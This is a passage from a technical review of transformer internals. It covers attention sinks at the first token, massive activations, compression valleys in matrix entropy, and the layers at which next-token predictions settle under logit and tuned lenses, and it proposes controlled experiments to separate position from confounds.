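The first token was an exception in several of these experiments. Oh and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored worse when later positions lost access to it, and the arithmetic subgraph fails without attention to it. The first token usually contains almost no information about the prompt. Llama and Mistral models insert the same special start token before every text, so position 1 holds none of the user's words. The first token's hidden state follows the most unusual trajectory in the grid, and it can distort measurements that combine all positions.

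### The same trajectory for every prompt

Position 1 can attend only to itself, so the attention weight a(1,1) is 1 in every head. The attention formula then reduces to

m(ℓ,1) = h(ℓ−1,1) + Σ_heads h(ℓ−1,1) · W_OV

No other token appears in it or in the feed-forward formula, so the embedding of the first token determines every later state in the column. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts with the same start token and found exactly the same states at position 1 at every layer they measured. They also recorded the norm, or length, of the vector:

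| State at position 1 | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| Layer 1 | 19.92 | 6.02 |
| Layer 6 | 593.68 | 265.00 |
| Layer 12 | 593.29 | 265.07 |
| Layer 21 | 594.55 | 268.78 |
| Last layer | 248.03 | 325.84 |

The norm of the first token's hidden state rises more than 500-fold within six layers and then hardly changes until near the end, when it drops in Llama but not in Mistral. While it is stable, it is about 14 times the typical norm at other positions in the same layer. Qwen models have no start token, so their hidden states across layers at position 1 depend on which token comes first.

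### How the vector becomes so large

Most of the length of the first token's hidden state comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward block in layer 7 adds the extreme values. They stay in the residual sum because the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those coordinates. The feed-forward blocks in layers 35 and 36 then cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

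In these models, a feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, Sun and colleagues approximate the output as

output_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised input, s is a particular direction, and λ_k is a learned constant that is very large for only a few coordinates. If the projection of x onto s doubles, the output quadruples. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become extreme together, in nearly fixed proportions.

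Attention at position 1 applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map turns the first token's vector toward s. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at position 1, and more than 98% developed massive activations in each of the seven models. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The main exceptions are full stops and newlines, because early heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

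Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block amplifies the first token more than the others, and the block produces the rest of the jump. They report such a layer in every model family they examined. But Sun and colleagues found that two feed-forward blocks produce the jump together in Qwen2.5-7B, so the single-layer explanation does not hold for every model.

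### How the large vector attracts attention

Before each attention block, the model normalises the vector. Without its learned scaling factors, the usual method for a vector of d coordinates is

Norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Suppose d is 4 and two different first tokens have the states (1000, −500, 3, 1) and (1000, −500, −2, 4). After normalisation they are about (1.79, −0.89, 0.005, 0.002) and (1.79, −0.89, −0.004, 0.007). Normalisation shrinks the extreme coordinates to a moderate size and the coordinates in which the tokens differ to almost zero, so the two vectors become nearly the same.

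An attention head multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the key for position 1, so the key is also nearly the same in every prompt. At a later position such as "is", the head computes a query and compares it with the keys of all visible positions. In some heads, most queries match the key for position 1 better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so the softmax gives position 1 most of the weight. This makes it an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. Shi and colleagues found that strong sinks appear in the layer right after the jump in norm.

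In Qwen3-4B, they also found that the first token's state points in almost the same direction for different inputs, even though this model has no start token. But the small remaining differences can still matter. In one early layer of Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found a head that attends almost entirely to position 1, and the identity of the first token explained 91% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output.

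It is less clear whether any first token can become a sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token of Llama-3.2-1B to position 9, a sink formed there and received up to 92% of the attention in the strongest head. When they replaced the start token with a random uncommon token, attention to position 1 stayed below 5%. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that nearly any token develops massive activations at position 1. However, the two studies used different Llama models, and Sun and colleagues counted massive activations rather than measuring attention. A random token might develop massive activations without attracting much attention.

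### Compression valleys

To describe all the hidden states of a layer at once, researchers stack them into a matrix X with one row per position. They then divide the total squared norm among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that accounts for the most. If p_j is the share of the j-th direction (its squared singular value divided by the total), the entropy of the matrix is

H = −Σ_j p_j · log₂(p_j)

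The matrix-based entropy of a layer is zero if all the tokens' hidden states lie along one direction and high if they spread evenly over many. It drops sharply in the middle layers of many models and later recovers, a pattern known as a compression valley. One earlier explanation was that the model discards unneeded information.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give a simpler cause. They ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The start token's norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy fell at the same layers. Across models, the changes in norm and entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. The correlation between norm and the share of heads with a sink was weaker, at 0.58.

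A short derivation shows why the entropy has to fall. Let M be the squared norm of the first row and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² = max ‖Xv‖² over all vectors v of length 1

Any particular v therefore gives a lower bound. If v points along the first row, that row contributes M, and every other row contributes its squared norm times cos²θ, where θ is its angle to the first row. These other contributions can't be negative, so

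σ₁² ≥ M and p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If M is much larger than R, a single direction accounts for almost the whole matrix, whatever the other rows contain.

Take 99 vectors of norm 1 and one of norm 1,000. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99, so the large vector holds 99.99% of the squared norm. To see what this does to the entropy, suppose that all 100 vectors are at right angles to one another:

| Norm of the first vector | Its share of the squared norm | Entropy with it | Entropy without it |
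|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.64 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 14 | 66% | 3.15 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.14 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 bits | 6.63 bits |

A common estimate of the number of dimensions is 2 to the power of the entropy. For the bottom row, this estimate is just over 1 with the first vector included and 99 without it.

The distortion depends on how large the first vector is relative to the others, not on how much it has grown. Ruscio and colleagues measured a ratio of about 14, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a ratio of around 100 in Llama 3 8B. In Gemma 7B, the start token's vector is large from the beginning, and the ratio rises because the other vectors shrink. Text length also matters. At a ratio of 14, the first vector accounts for 66% of the total squared norm in a 100-token text but only 2% in a 10,000-token text.

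### What this does to measurements

A very large first vector can also distort averages. In the example with a vector of norm 1,000, the average norm is 11, although 99 of the 100 vectors have a norm of 1. If we average the vectors themselves, the first contributes a component of length 10 and the other 99 together contribute about 0.1. If two texts have the same start token and their other vectors are all at right angles to one another, their average vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but dropping position 1 reduces it to 0. Subtracting the average from every row before computing the entropy doesn't solve the problem, since a single direction still holds 99.99% of the squared norm.

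Comparing the last position with the average of earlier positions may therefore amount to comparing it with the start token. Cosine similarity between individual positions is safer because it ignores vector length, and the first token is in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs in a 100-token sequence. The simplest check is to repeat the measurement without position 1 or any other position that has massive activations.

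Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause of the valley by shrinking the start token's vector while the model ran. In Llama 3 8B, they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution at that token, which kept the token's norm within twice that of other tokens. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02 (their plots use a normalised scale, so these values aren't comparable with the table above). This confirms that the large vector produces most of the valley. Unlike dropping a row after the run, this change also affects what later layers compute at other positions.

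The same result weakens one of their interpretations. They propose that models mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. Linear classifiers did best on states from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, which they attribute to the compression. But by their analysis, the entropy in those layers depends almost entirely on the norm of the start token, so researchers would need to measure the states at other positions separately to learn whether those have become simpler.

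Some of position 1's influence may also remain in the data after that position is dropped. When many positions attend to the same sink, each receives a multiple of the same vector. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, looked for this shared component in the attention outputs of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first centred and rescaled every coordinate so that a few large ones could not dominate the result. The strongest pattern across positions still often matched how much each position attended to the sink, far more closely than chance would predict.

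### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Sun and colleagues describe a mechanism in which massive activations lead to attention sinks. Shi and colleagues likewise describe sinks as a consequence of the first token's large and rigid state. The experiment on Llama 3 8B seems to support both accounts, because keeping the start token's norm small removed the sinks at every layer. In the unmodified model, 85% to 100% of heads have a sink.

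Sun and colleagues also trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch, and these results point the other way. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink, and perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better:

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
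| The same, but normalise only queries and keys at the input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

In three of these models, massive activations shrink to between 2% and 14% of their usual size while sinks remain common. In the last row, sinks become rare while the largest activation grows tenfold. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks.

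The results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible. A standard model learns to produce its sinks with massive activations, so removing those activations from the finished model removes the sinks. A model that can't produce massive activations during training learns another way to make the first token's key distinctive. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention exceptions in which removing the compression from a finished model leaves the sinks in place.

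Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the cause runs in the opposite direction. They start from a puzzle: normalisation removes the length of a vector before each block uses it, so why would a model learn such extreme values? Their answer comes from the gradients that training sends backwards. Let v₁ be the value vector at position 1, which a head copies when it attends there, and let g_t be the gradient at the head's output at position t. Then

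gradient at v₁ = Σ_t a(t,1) · g_t

If many positions attend mostly to the first token, their gradients add up there. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average at the next 31 positions. In the backward pass, normalisation shrinks gradients roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the vector it normalises. A massive activation at the first token therefore shrinks this concentrated gradient before it reaches the lower layers.

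They tested the idea by training models modified to weaken the gradients to the value vectors. Sinks remained and massive activations shrank, even in a version that changed only the backward pass. This is good evidence that gradients help create massive activations, but one row of the table above is hard to explain with the theory. Training only on distant positions made sinks rarer, which should have left less gradient to dampen and so produced smaller activations, but the activations grew. The sink ratio only counts heads, so a few strong sinks might still have concentrated a lot of gradient.

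The size of the activations depends partly on weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the peak size in a 51-million-parameter model was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. Without weight decay, activations in Sun and colleagues' model reached 12,275, but its sink ratio fell to 33.8%, so larger activations did not bring more sinks. When McClendon and colleagues trained identical models from different random starting points, the coordinates with extreme values changed from run to run, and the sink was not always at position 1.

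### What a sink may be for

Softmax weights add up to 1, so an attention head can't give every token zero weight. But the start token's value vector is close to zero, so a head can leave the state at "is" almost unchanged by giving the start token 95% of its weight and the other tokens only 5%.

Barbero and others proposed in 2025 that sinks limit the mixing of representations, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues adopt this explanation. If every layer averaged over many positions, the states would become more and more alike, and sinks slow this down. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which falls by about half when massive activations appear. The drop fits the explanation but does little to test it, because attention that concentrates on one token has low entropy by definition.

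Experiments with gates suggest that models use sinks to switch heads off when they have no better way to do so. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so it can switch the head off. Sun and colleagues found that adding a gate to each head, computed from the current hidden state, lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% and left perplexity at 10.1. Gates that did not depend on the current state had little effect. Kim and colleagues report that gating reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in another model. Qwen3-Next uses this design.

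Sun and colleagues connect this to short-range prediction. Heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the sink may let them ignore distant text that isn't useful. In support of this, the sink ratio dropped when they trained only on distant positions. Sinks do not seem to collect a summary of the text. At the positions with the most attention in Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues' probes identified the topic 22% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

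A model trained with sinks comes to depend on them. Shi and colleagues masked some of the first token's coordinates, setting them to zero before each attention block from layer 7 onward in Qwen3-4B. Masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91. Masking all of them lowered it to 37.89, but a model fine-tuned with the full mask reached 62.24. Much of the drop therefore comes from removing values the model was trained to use.

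### How position 1 supplies absolute position

Removing the causal mask eliminates only part of the effect of absolute position that Ruscio and colleagues measured. They traced some of the rest to position 1.

The start token's state is the same in every prompt, so a head that can recognise it and is sensitive to distance could use it to estimate how far along the text a token is. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token, which reduced the remaining effect by 40% at the first five positions.

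Ruscio and colleagues also replaced the state at position 1, at every layer, with an average of states from the middle of the same prompt. The effect then rose by 28% instead of falling. These averages differ from prompt to prompt, and the method counts that variation as additional position information. They conclude that the original signal depends on the state being constant.

They have not identified the source of the other 60%. The position information also doesn't seem to depend on a small group of heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced the total effect of absolute position by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

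## When predictions settle at different positions

In nostalgebraist's 2020 post on GPT-2, some positions reached their prediction in much later layers than others. Three commas in one passage followed different paths through the layers, so the identity of a token doesn't determine its path. Another text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the readout ranked it first only in the last few layers, although the task required only copying.

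These were single passages in an early model. Researchers have since followed many thousands of predictions in larger models and confirmed that predictions settle at different depths. It is harder to tell whether the position itself matters, or only the token there and how easily the model can predict the next one.

### First appearance and settling depth

Let top(ℓ,t) be the token with the highest score in the readout at layer ℓ and position t. The settling depth is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same up to the last layer L:

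s(t) = min { ℓ : top(ℓ′,t) = top(L,t) for every ℓ′ from ℓ to L }

The first appearance is the earliest layer at which the final token is on top, even if it loses that place again:

f(t) = min { ℓ : top(ℓ,t) = top(L,t) }

So f(t) is never later than s(t), but it can be much earlier. Here are invented readouts from a model with eight layers, at two positions in "The capital of Italy is":

| Layer | Top token at "Italy" | Top token at "is" |
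|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | , | the |
| 3 | is | Rome |
| 4 | is | a |
| 5 | is | Rome |
| 6 | is | Milan |
| 7 | is | Rome |
| 8 | is | Rome |

The first appearance is at layer 3 for both positions, but the settling depth is 3 at "Italy" and 7 at "is".

Like top-1 agreement, settling depth does not measure how confident the model is or whether its final prediction is correct. It is also sensitive to near ties. If "Milan" leads "Rome" by 0.31 to 0.30 at layer 6, a tiny change in one score would move the settling depth from 7 to 5.

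To compare models with different numbers of layers, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) rescales the settling depth from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. With layers numbered from 1, the formula is (s−1)/(L−1), which gives 6/7, or 0.86, for "is" in the table.

### Early guesses and later revision

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random points and read the last position of each fragment. They used the tuned lens, which passes a state through a linear map and an offset, fitted separately for each layer, before unembedding it. (The plain logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers of these models, so the results below depend on the lens.)

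The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, they account for more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer and about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent are the top prediction in only about 10% of the early readouts, and in roughly four times as many at the end.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, the top prediction after layer 1 usually changes by the last layer. This happens about 80% of the time when the early prediction is a frequent token, and almost always when it is a rare one. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. After one layer, a state contains little information about the rest of the text, so a common token is the best guess. Later layers add context and usually replace that guess.

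An early guess that matches the final prediction doesn't necessarily mean the prediction settled early. If a lens returned "the" at every position in the lower half of a model, then wherever the model ended up predicting "the", the prediction would appear to have settled at layer 1, even though the lens's output contained no information about the text.

This affects the comparison by part of speech, for which Gupta and colleagues used 100,000 fragments per category. They classified the word the model predicted, not the word at the position they read. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20 of 32. In the example prompt, we therefore expect "of" to appear early at "capital" and "Rome" to appear late at "is".

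The order was similar when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks. For rank 1, this is the settling depth. But the average for determiners combines positions where the context already called for a determiner with positions where the default guess happened to be right. They link the early appearance of these words to their high frequency.

A model can also narrow its prediction to a set of answers before it settles on one. Gupta and colleagues gave the models exam questions with options A to D, and film reviews to label as positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the second half.

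They tested this without a lens by patching. They took the state at the answer position for a review and inserted it at the same layer for an exam question. After a patch in an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter, because attention could still bring in the letters from the exam question. After a patch in a later layer, attention no longer did so effectively, and the model answered "positive" or "negative". The experiment therefore shows by which layer the state at the answer position determines the kind of answer, but not when the model chooses between A and B.

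The lens predicted this transition well in three of the models but not in Llama-3-8B. In that model, the top tokens for reviews included "neutral", which was not one of the options.

### Answers with several tokens

Successive positions can be compared when an answer has several tokens, such as "New York City". After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model predicts "New" at the answer position, then "York" and "City" at the next two. Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which each answer token first appeared, using facts that the models recalled correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens appeared on average at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Single-token answers appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer appeared at around layer 25 in both models.

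Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers because the model also has to anticipate the tokens that complete it. Their check on wrong answers counts against this explanation. When the models named the wrong thing, multi-token answers needed no more layers than single-token ones, even though the model would still have to anticipate the rest of a multi-token name. They also hypothesize that wrong facts take less effort to recall.

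A simpler explanation for why later tokens appear at earlier layers is that they are easier to predict, since only a few continuations are likely once a text contains "New York". The averages also come from different facts. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token's average covers 353 prompts and the second token's covers 2,085, so some of the difference may come from the selection. In this test, the answer position probably settles late because its prediction is the hardest of the three, rather than because it ends the prompt.

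### Three phases, one average

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the layers into three phases. They fitted tuned lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and then studied the fitted maps themselves. For each layer, they took the k directions of the hidden state that the lens corrects most strongly, and compared them with the k directions for the next layer:

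similarity(ℓ) = (1/k) · Σ_r cos θ_r

The angles θ_r measure how far the two sets of directions are rotated from each other. The similarity is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity rises in the early layers, stays high in the middle and falls near the end. The researchers place the phase boundaries at the two bends in this curve.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Final token on top, tuned lens | Final token on top, logit lens |
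|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | rises from about 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| 2 | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| 3 | 21% | rises further | 30% to 50% |

(The paper also gives the starting value as 28% to 33%.) According to Lombardo and colleagues, the first phase puts several candidates into the state, the second raises one above the others, and the third converts it into a form the unembedding can read. In models with more layers, most of the extra layers belong to the second phase.

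These numbers agree with guess-then-refine better than the names suggest. If the model's final prediction already ranks first in 20% of the readouts after layer 1, the top token must change in the other 80%, which is close to the share that Gupta and colleagues found. One paper calls these early predictions guesses, and the other calls them candidates. A lens that always returned "the" would match only 4% to 5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, so the first layer's readouts seem to use some information about the text, even if only the identity of the current token.

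We can't tell from the phases when a particular position settles. A lens applies the same map to every position in a layer, so the similarity curve describes whole layers rather than individual tokens. The method is also designed to find exactly one boundary in each half of the model, and the share of positions where the final token ranks first rises smoothly across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they did not intervene on the states.

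### Harder problems at the same position

The family puzzles of Curth and colleagues allow a more direct test of difficulty. Every story ends with a sentence like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the researchers always take their readings at the final "'s". The answer is one of 14 family words, such as "grandson". The number of relationships the model has to combine varies from 2 to 10.

In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, the share of correct readouts began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer regardless of chain length. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use later layers to combine partial results, but they averaged over all the tokens in each answer. Such an average can mix positions that settle 15 layers apart,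 as in the three-token facts.

Curth and colleagues also patched the word for one relationship and found that, in longer stories, its information moved to other positions at lower layers. It also began to reach the final token at earlier layers, but not in stories with more varied relationships. The model therefore seems to spread the exchange of information between positions over more layers when stories are longer.

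They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 puzzles. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer rose in later layers for harder puzzles, especially in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights (a method called LoRA), the models reached the answer at a similar depth for every chain length. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which were longer than any in training. A model can learn to match its depth to the problem, but the need to keep processing ordinary text may limit how far it does so.

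The test keeps the current token and the set of answers constant, but stories with more links are also longer, so difficulty and context length increase together.

### How late predictions settle in six models

Hu measured settling depth in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, always choosing the most probable token, and Hu read the generated positions with the logit lens. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeded half in five of the six models. The median settling depth in gpt-oss-20B was 0.87.

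A minority of tokens settled much earlier, which pulled the mean below the median in five models. The readouts also concentrated on fewer tokens in the middle layers, before the top token settled. This fits the order Gupta and colleagues found for exam questions, where a few candidates emerged first and the model chose among them later.

Llama-3.1-8B, which settled earliest, is the only one of the six models with no training after pre-training. It also tended to repeat itself, and in one run of 2,048 tokens it used only 45 different ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may account for some of the early settling. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B settled latest and was the most repetitive model on one of the nine prompts.

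The layer at which a prediction appears to settle also depends on the lens. In the second phase described by Lombardo and colleagues, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first several times as often as the logit lens did. Hu's settling layers are therefore the first layers where the unembedding could reliably decode the tokens, and a trained lens might have given earlier ones.

### Why geometry and readouts can disagree

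A readout reduces a hidden state to one score per vocabulary token, while geometric measures compare hidden states by angle or distance. Suppose a state has two coordinates, which are the scores for "Rome" and "Milan". Moving from (1, 0.9) to (1, −1) turns the vector by 87 degrees but keeps "Rome" as the top token, while moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) turns it by only 0.6 degrees but makes "Milan" the top token.

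This is important for interpreting the final-layer jump. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure the turn at each layer by a displacement between 0 and 1:

Ψ(ℓ) = (1 − cos(h(ℓ−1,t), h(ℓ,t))) / 2

The first move in the example has a displacement of 0.47, and the second almost zero. In the open models that Shibata and colleagues examined, most middle layers had displacements below 0.1, and the last layer or the one before it had a much larger one. They add up the increases from a layer ℓ to the end:

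jump rate(ℓ) = 100 · Σ_{k=ℓ}^{L} max(0, Ψ(k) − Ψ(k−1))

For the last layer alone, the rate in Pythia-1B rose from 1.0 after a fifth of its training to 11.2 at the end. In OLMo-7B it rose from 4.9 to 10.3. The number of updates seems to matter as well as the amount of text. Of two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the one trained with 20,000 updates had a rate of 1.9, and the one trained with 200,000 had a rate of 7.2.

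The jump also appears in a LayerSkip model, which its developers trained to predict the next token from its middle layers as well as its last. The final turn may therefore mostly convert a prediction made in earlier layers into the form that the unembedding requires, as in the third phase proposed by Lombardo and colleagues.

Shibata and colleagues see the jump as a sign that the middle layers do too little. They added a penalty on displacement to the training loss, with the largest weights on the last layers. A penalty on the last layer alone would move the jump to the layer before it. Models with up to 3.4 billion parameters trained this way performed better on standard tasks, so a large jump isn't necessary for good predictions.

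### Competition between end states

An angle between neighbouring layers says nothing about where a trajectory is heading. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compare each intermediate state with its own final state and with the final states of other texts. They took 1,024 passages of 256 tokens and followed the last position of each through six models. Another passage's final state is a competitor at layer ℓ if it is closer to the current state than the trajectory's own final state:

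competitors(ℓ,i) = { j : d(h_i(ℓ), y_j) < d(h_i(ℓ), y_i) }

Here h_i(ℓ) is the state for passage i after layer ℓ, y_i is that passage's final state, y_j is the final state of passage j, and d is either cosine or Euclidean distance. From the first layer onward, h_i(ℓ) was closer to y_i than to the average alternative. But in five models, hundreds of individual alternatives were closer than y_i by Euclidean distance through much of the network's depth.

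High-dimensional geometry can explain how both are possible. In a simplified model where the alternatives point in random directions, the expected share of competitors is about

1 − Φ(a · √D)

where D is the number of dimensions, a is the cosine between the current state and its own final state, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,500 dimensions and a cosine of 0.01, about 31% of the alternatives are closer, or 316 out of 1,023. At a cosine of 0.05, only about 6 remain. A small and steady turn can therefore make the competition collapse within a few layers, which might look like a sudden decision.

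The two distances can also disagree. Let r be the length of the current state as a fraction of the final state's length, and c the cosine between them. Then

(distance / final length)² = r² + 1 − 2rc

If c grows from 0.1 to 0.4 while r grows from 0.2 to 0.8, the right-hand side is 1 at both ends. The state's direction is closer to that of the final state, but the Euclidean distance between the two states is the same. Mudarisov and colleagues found plateaus of this kind in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

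They also prove that a state moving in a straight line toward its final state can lose competitors but never gain any. In the real models, new competitors appeared by cosine distance, even as the average number fell. So the trajectories aren't straight, and a state can move back toward an end state it had moved away from. This resembles the lens readout that goes from "Rome" to "Milan" and back, although the two don't have to happen together.

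A final state also contains more information than the top predicted token. Two texts that both end by predicting "Rome" have different final states, and one can remain a competitor of the other after both predictions have settled on "Rome". However, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the less probable a token was in a given context, the farther that context's final state was, by cosine distance, from the final states of other texts that predicted the same token.

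### Average trajectories hide individual ones

Most of the figures above are averages over many positions. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, shows how much an average can leave out. He grouped positions in Wikipedia articles by the token that came next. For example, the group for "dog" contains the position of "the" in "he walked the dog" and the position of "her" in "she fed her dog". He averaged the states of each group at every layer of Pythia-160M, then tried to predict the step from one layer to the next with a linear map plus an offset.

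For the average trajectories, only about 3% of the variation in the steps required something more complicated. For individual states, the median was 17% and some layers reached 25%. Averaging cancels much of what a layer does in response to a particular context, and the smooth path that remains may not match that of any single position. Averaging settling depths has the same problem. If half the positions settle at layer 5 and half at layer 25, the average is layer 15, where none of them settle.

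Quemy also ranked the average trajectories by how closely they pointed in the overall mean direction. The rankings at the embeddings and at the last layer had a correlation of 0.76. Before the first layer, these averages contain only the embeddings of the tokens that precede words such as "dog". Some of the difference between two final states may therefore already be present in those embeddings, before the model combines any context.

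### Does position itself matter?

The number of tokens before a position might affect the layer at which its prediction settles, and so might the distance to the information the prediction requires. Because of the causal mask, being the last token has no effect of its own.

In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave the model a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different places in the prompt. Kongmanee then measured s − f, the number of layers between the first appearance of the correct answer and the layer where it became final. The answer first appeared at a similar depth in each case, but the gap was smallest when the document was at the beginning or end and largest when it was in the middle.

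This experiment moves the relevant information while the researcher keeps reading the same answer position. Only questions the model answers correctly have such a gap, and models answer fewer correctly when the document is in the middle, so the averages cover different questions. The answer can also appear early by chance, which would widen the gap without any additional processing. Still, the result shows that the arrangement of earlier text can affect how a prediction settles at the same answer position.

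Comparisons between different positions are much harder to interpret. Take the rounded averages from Gupta and colleagues, layer 5 for function words and layer 20 for content words, and assume that position has no effect at all. Suppose that 60% of the earlier positions in a set of prompts predict function words, but only 10% of the answer positions do. The averages would be

earlier positions: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11

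answer positions: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5

The answer positions would seem to need 7.5 more layers, purely because prompts tend to ask for content words. The studies control for different parts of this problem:

| Study | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, parts of speech | kind of word predicted | current token, predictability, context length |
| Gupta and colleagues, multi-token facts | correctness of the answer | current and predicted token, predictability |
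| Curth and colleagues | current token, set of possible answers | context length, which grows with difficulty |
| Hu | the nine prompts | current and predicted token, predictability, context length |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | context length; in one control, also the current token | predicted token, predictability |
| Quemy | next token in the text | current token, predictability, context length |
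| Kongmanee | question and number of documents | place of the relevant document |

Lombardo and colleagues average over all positions, so they control for none of these factors. The control by Mudarisov and colleagues comes closest to isolating the current token. When they compared only passages that ended in the same token, more competitors remained, and the early preference for the correct final state weakened but did not disappear. The current token therefore accounts for some of the preference, but probably not all of it.

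### Separating position from the other causes

A better experiment would change one factor at a time and compare settling depths in pairs of prompts. Four kinds of pair would cover the main confounds:

| Pair of prompts | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Italy is", alone and after 500 tokens of unrelated text | context length | current token, predicted token |
| "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of Italy is called" | current token | predicted token |
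| "The capital of Italy is" and "The reason for this is" | predicted token | current token |
| "The capital of Italy is" and "My favourite city in Italy is" | predictability | current token, predicted token |

The researcher would first have to check the final predictions. In the first pair, "Rome" should be the top prediction for both prompts, with nearly the same probability. Otherwise the unrelated text has also changed how difficult the prediction is. In the third pair, the probability of "Rome" should similarly be close to the probability of "that". The second pair adds one token to the context, but the first pair would show whether the extra token is likely to matter.

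With a few hundred sentences of each kind, one could report the distribution of the differences in s and f, and repeat the measurement with a second lens. The unrelated text should vary in length and content, because a new document can itself affect the results.

For ordinary text, where such pairs are rare, a regression could separate the same factors less cleanly:

s(t) = a(current token) + b(predicted token) + c · p(t) + d · ln t + e · answer(t) + error

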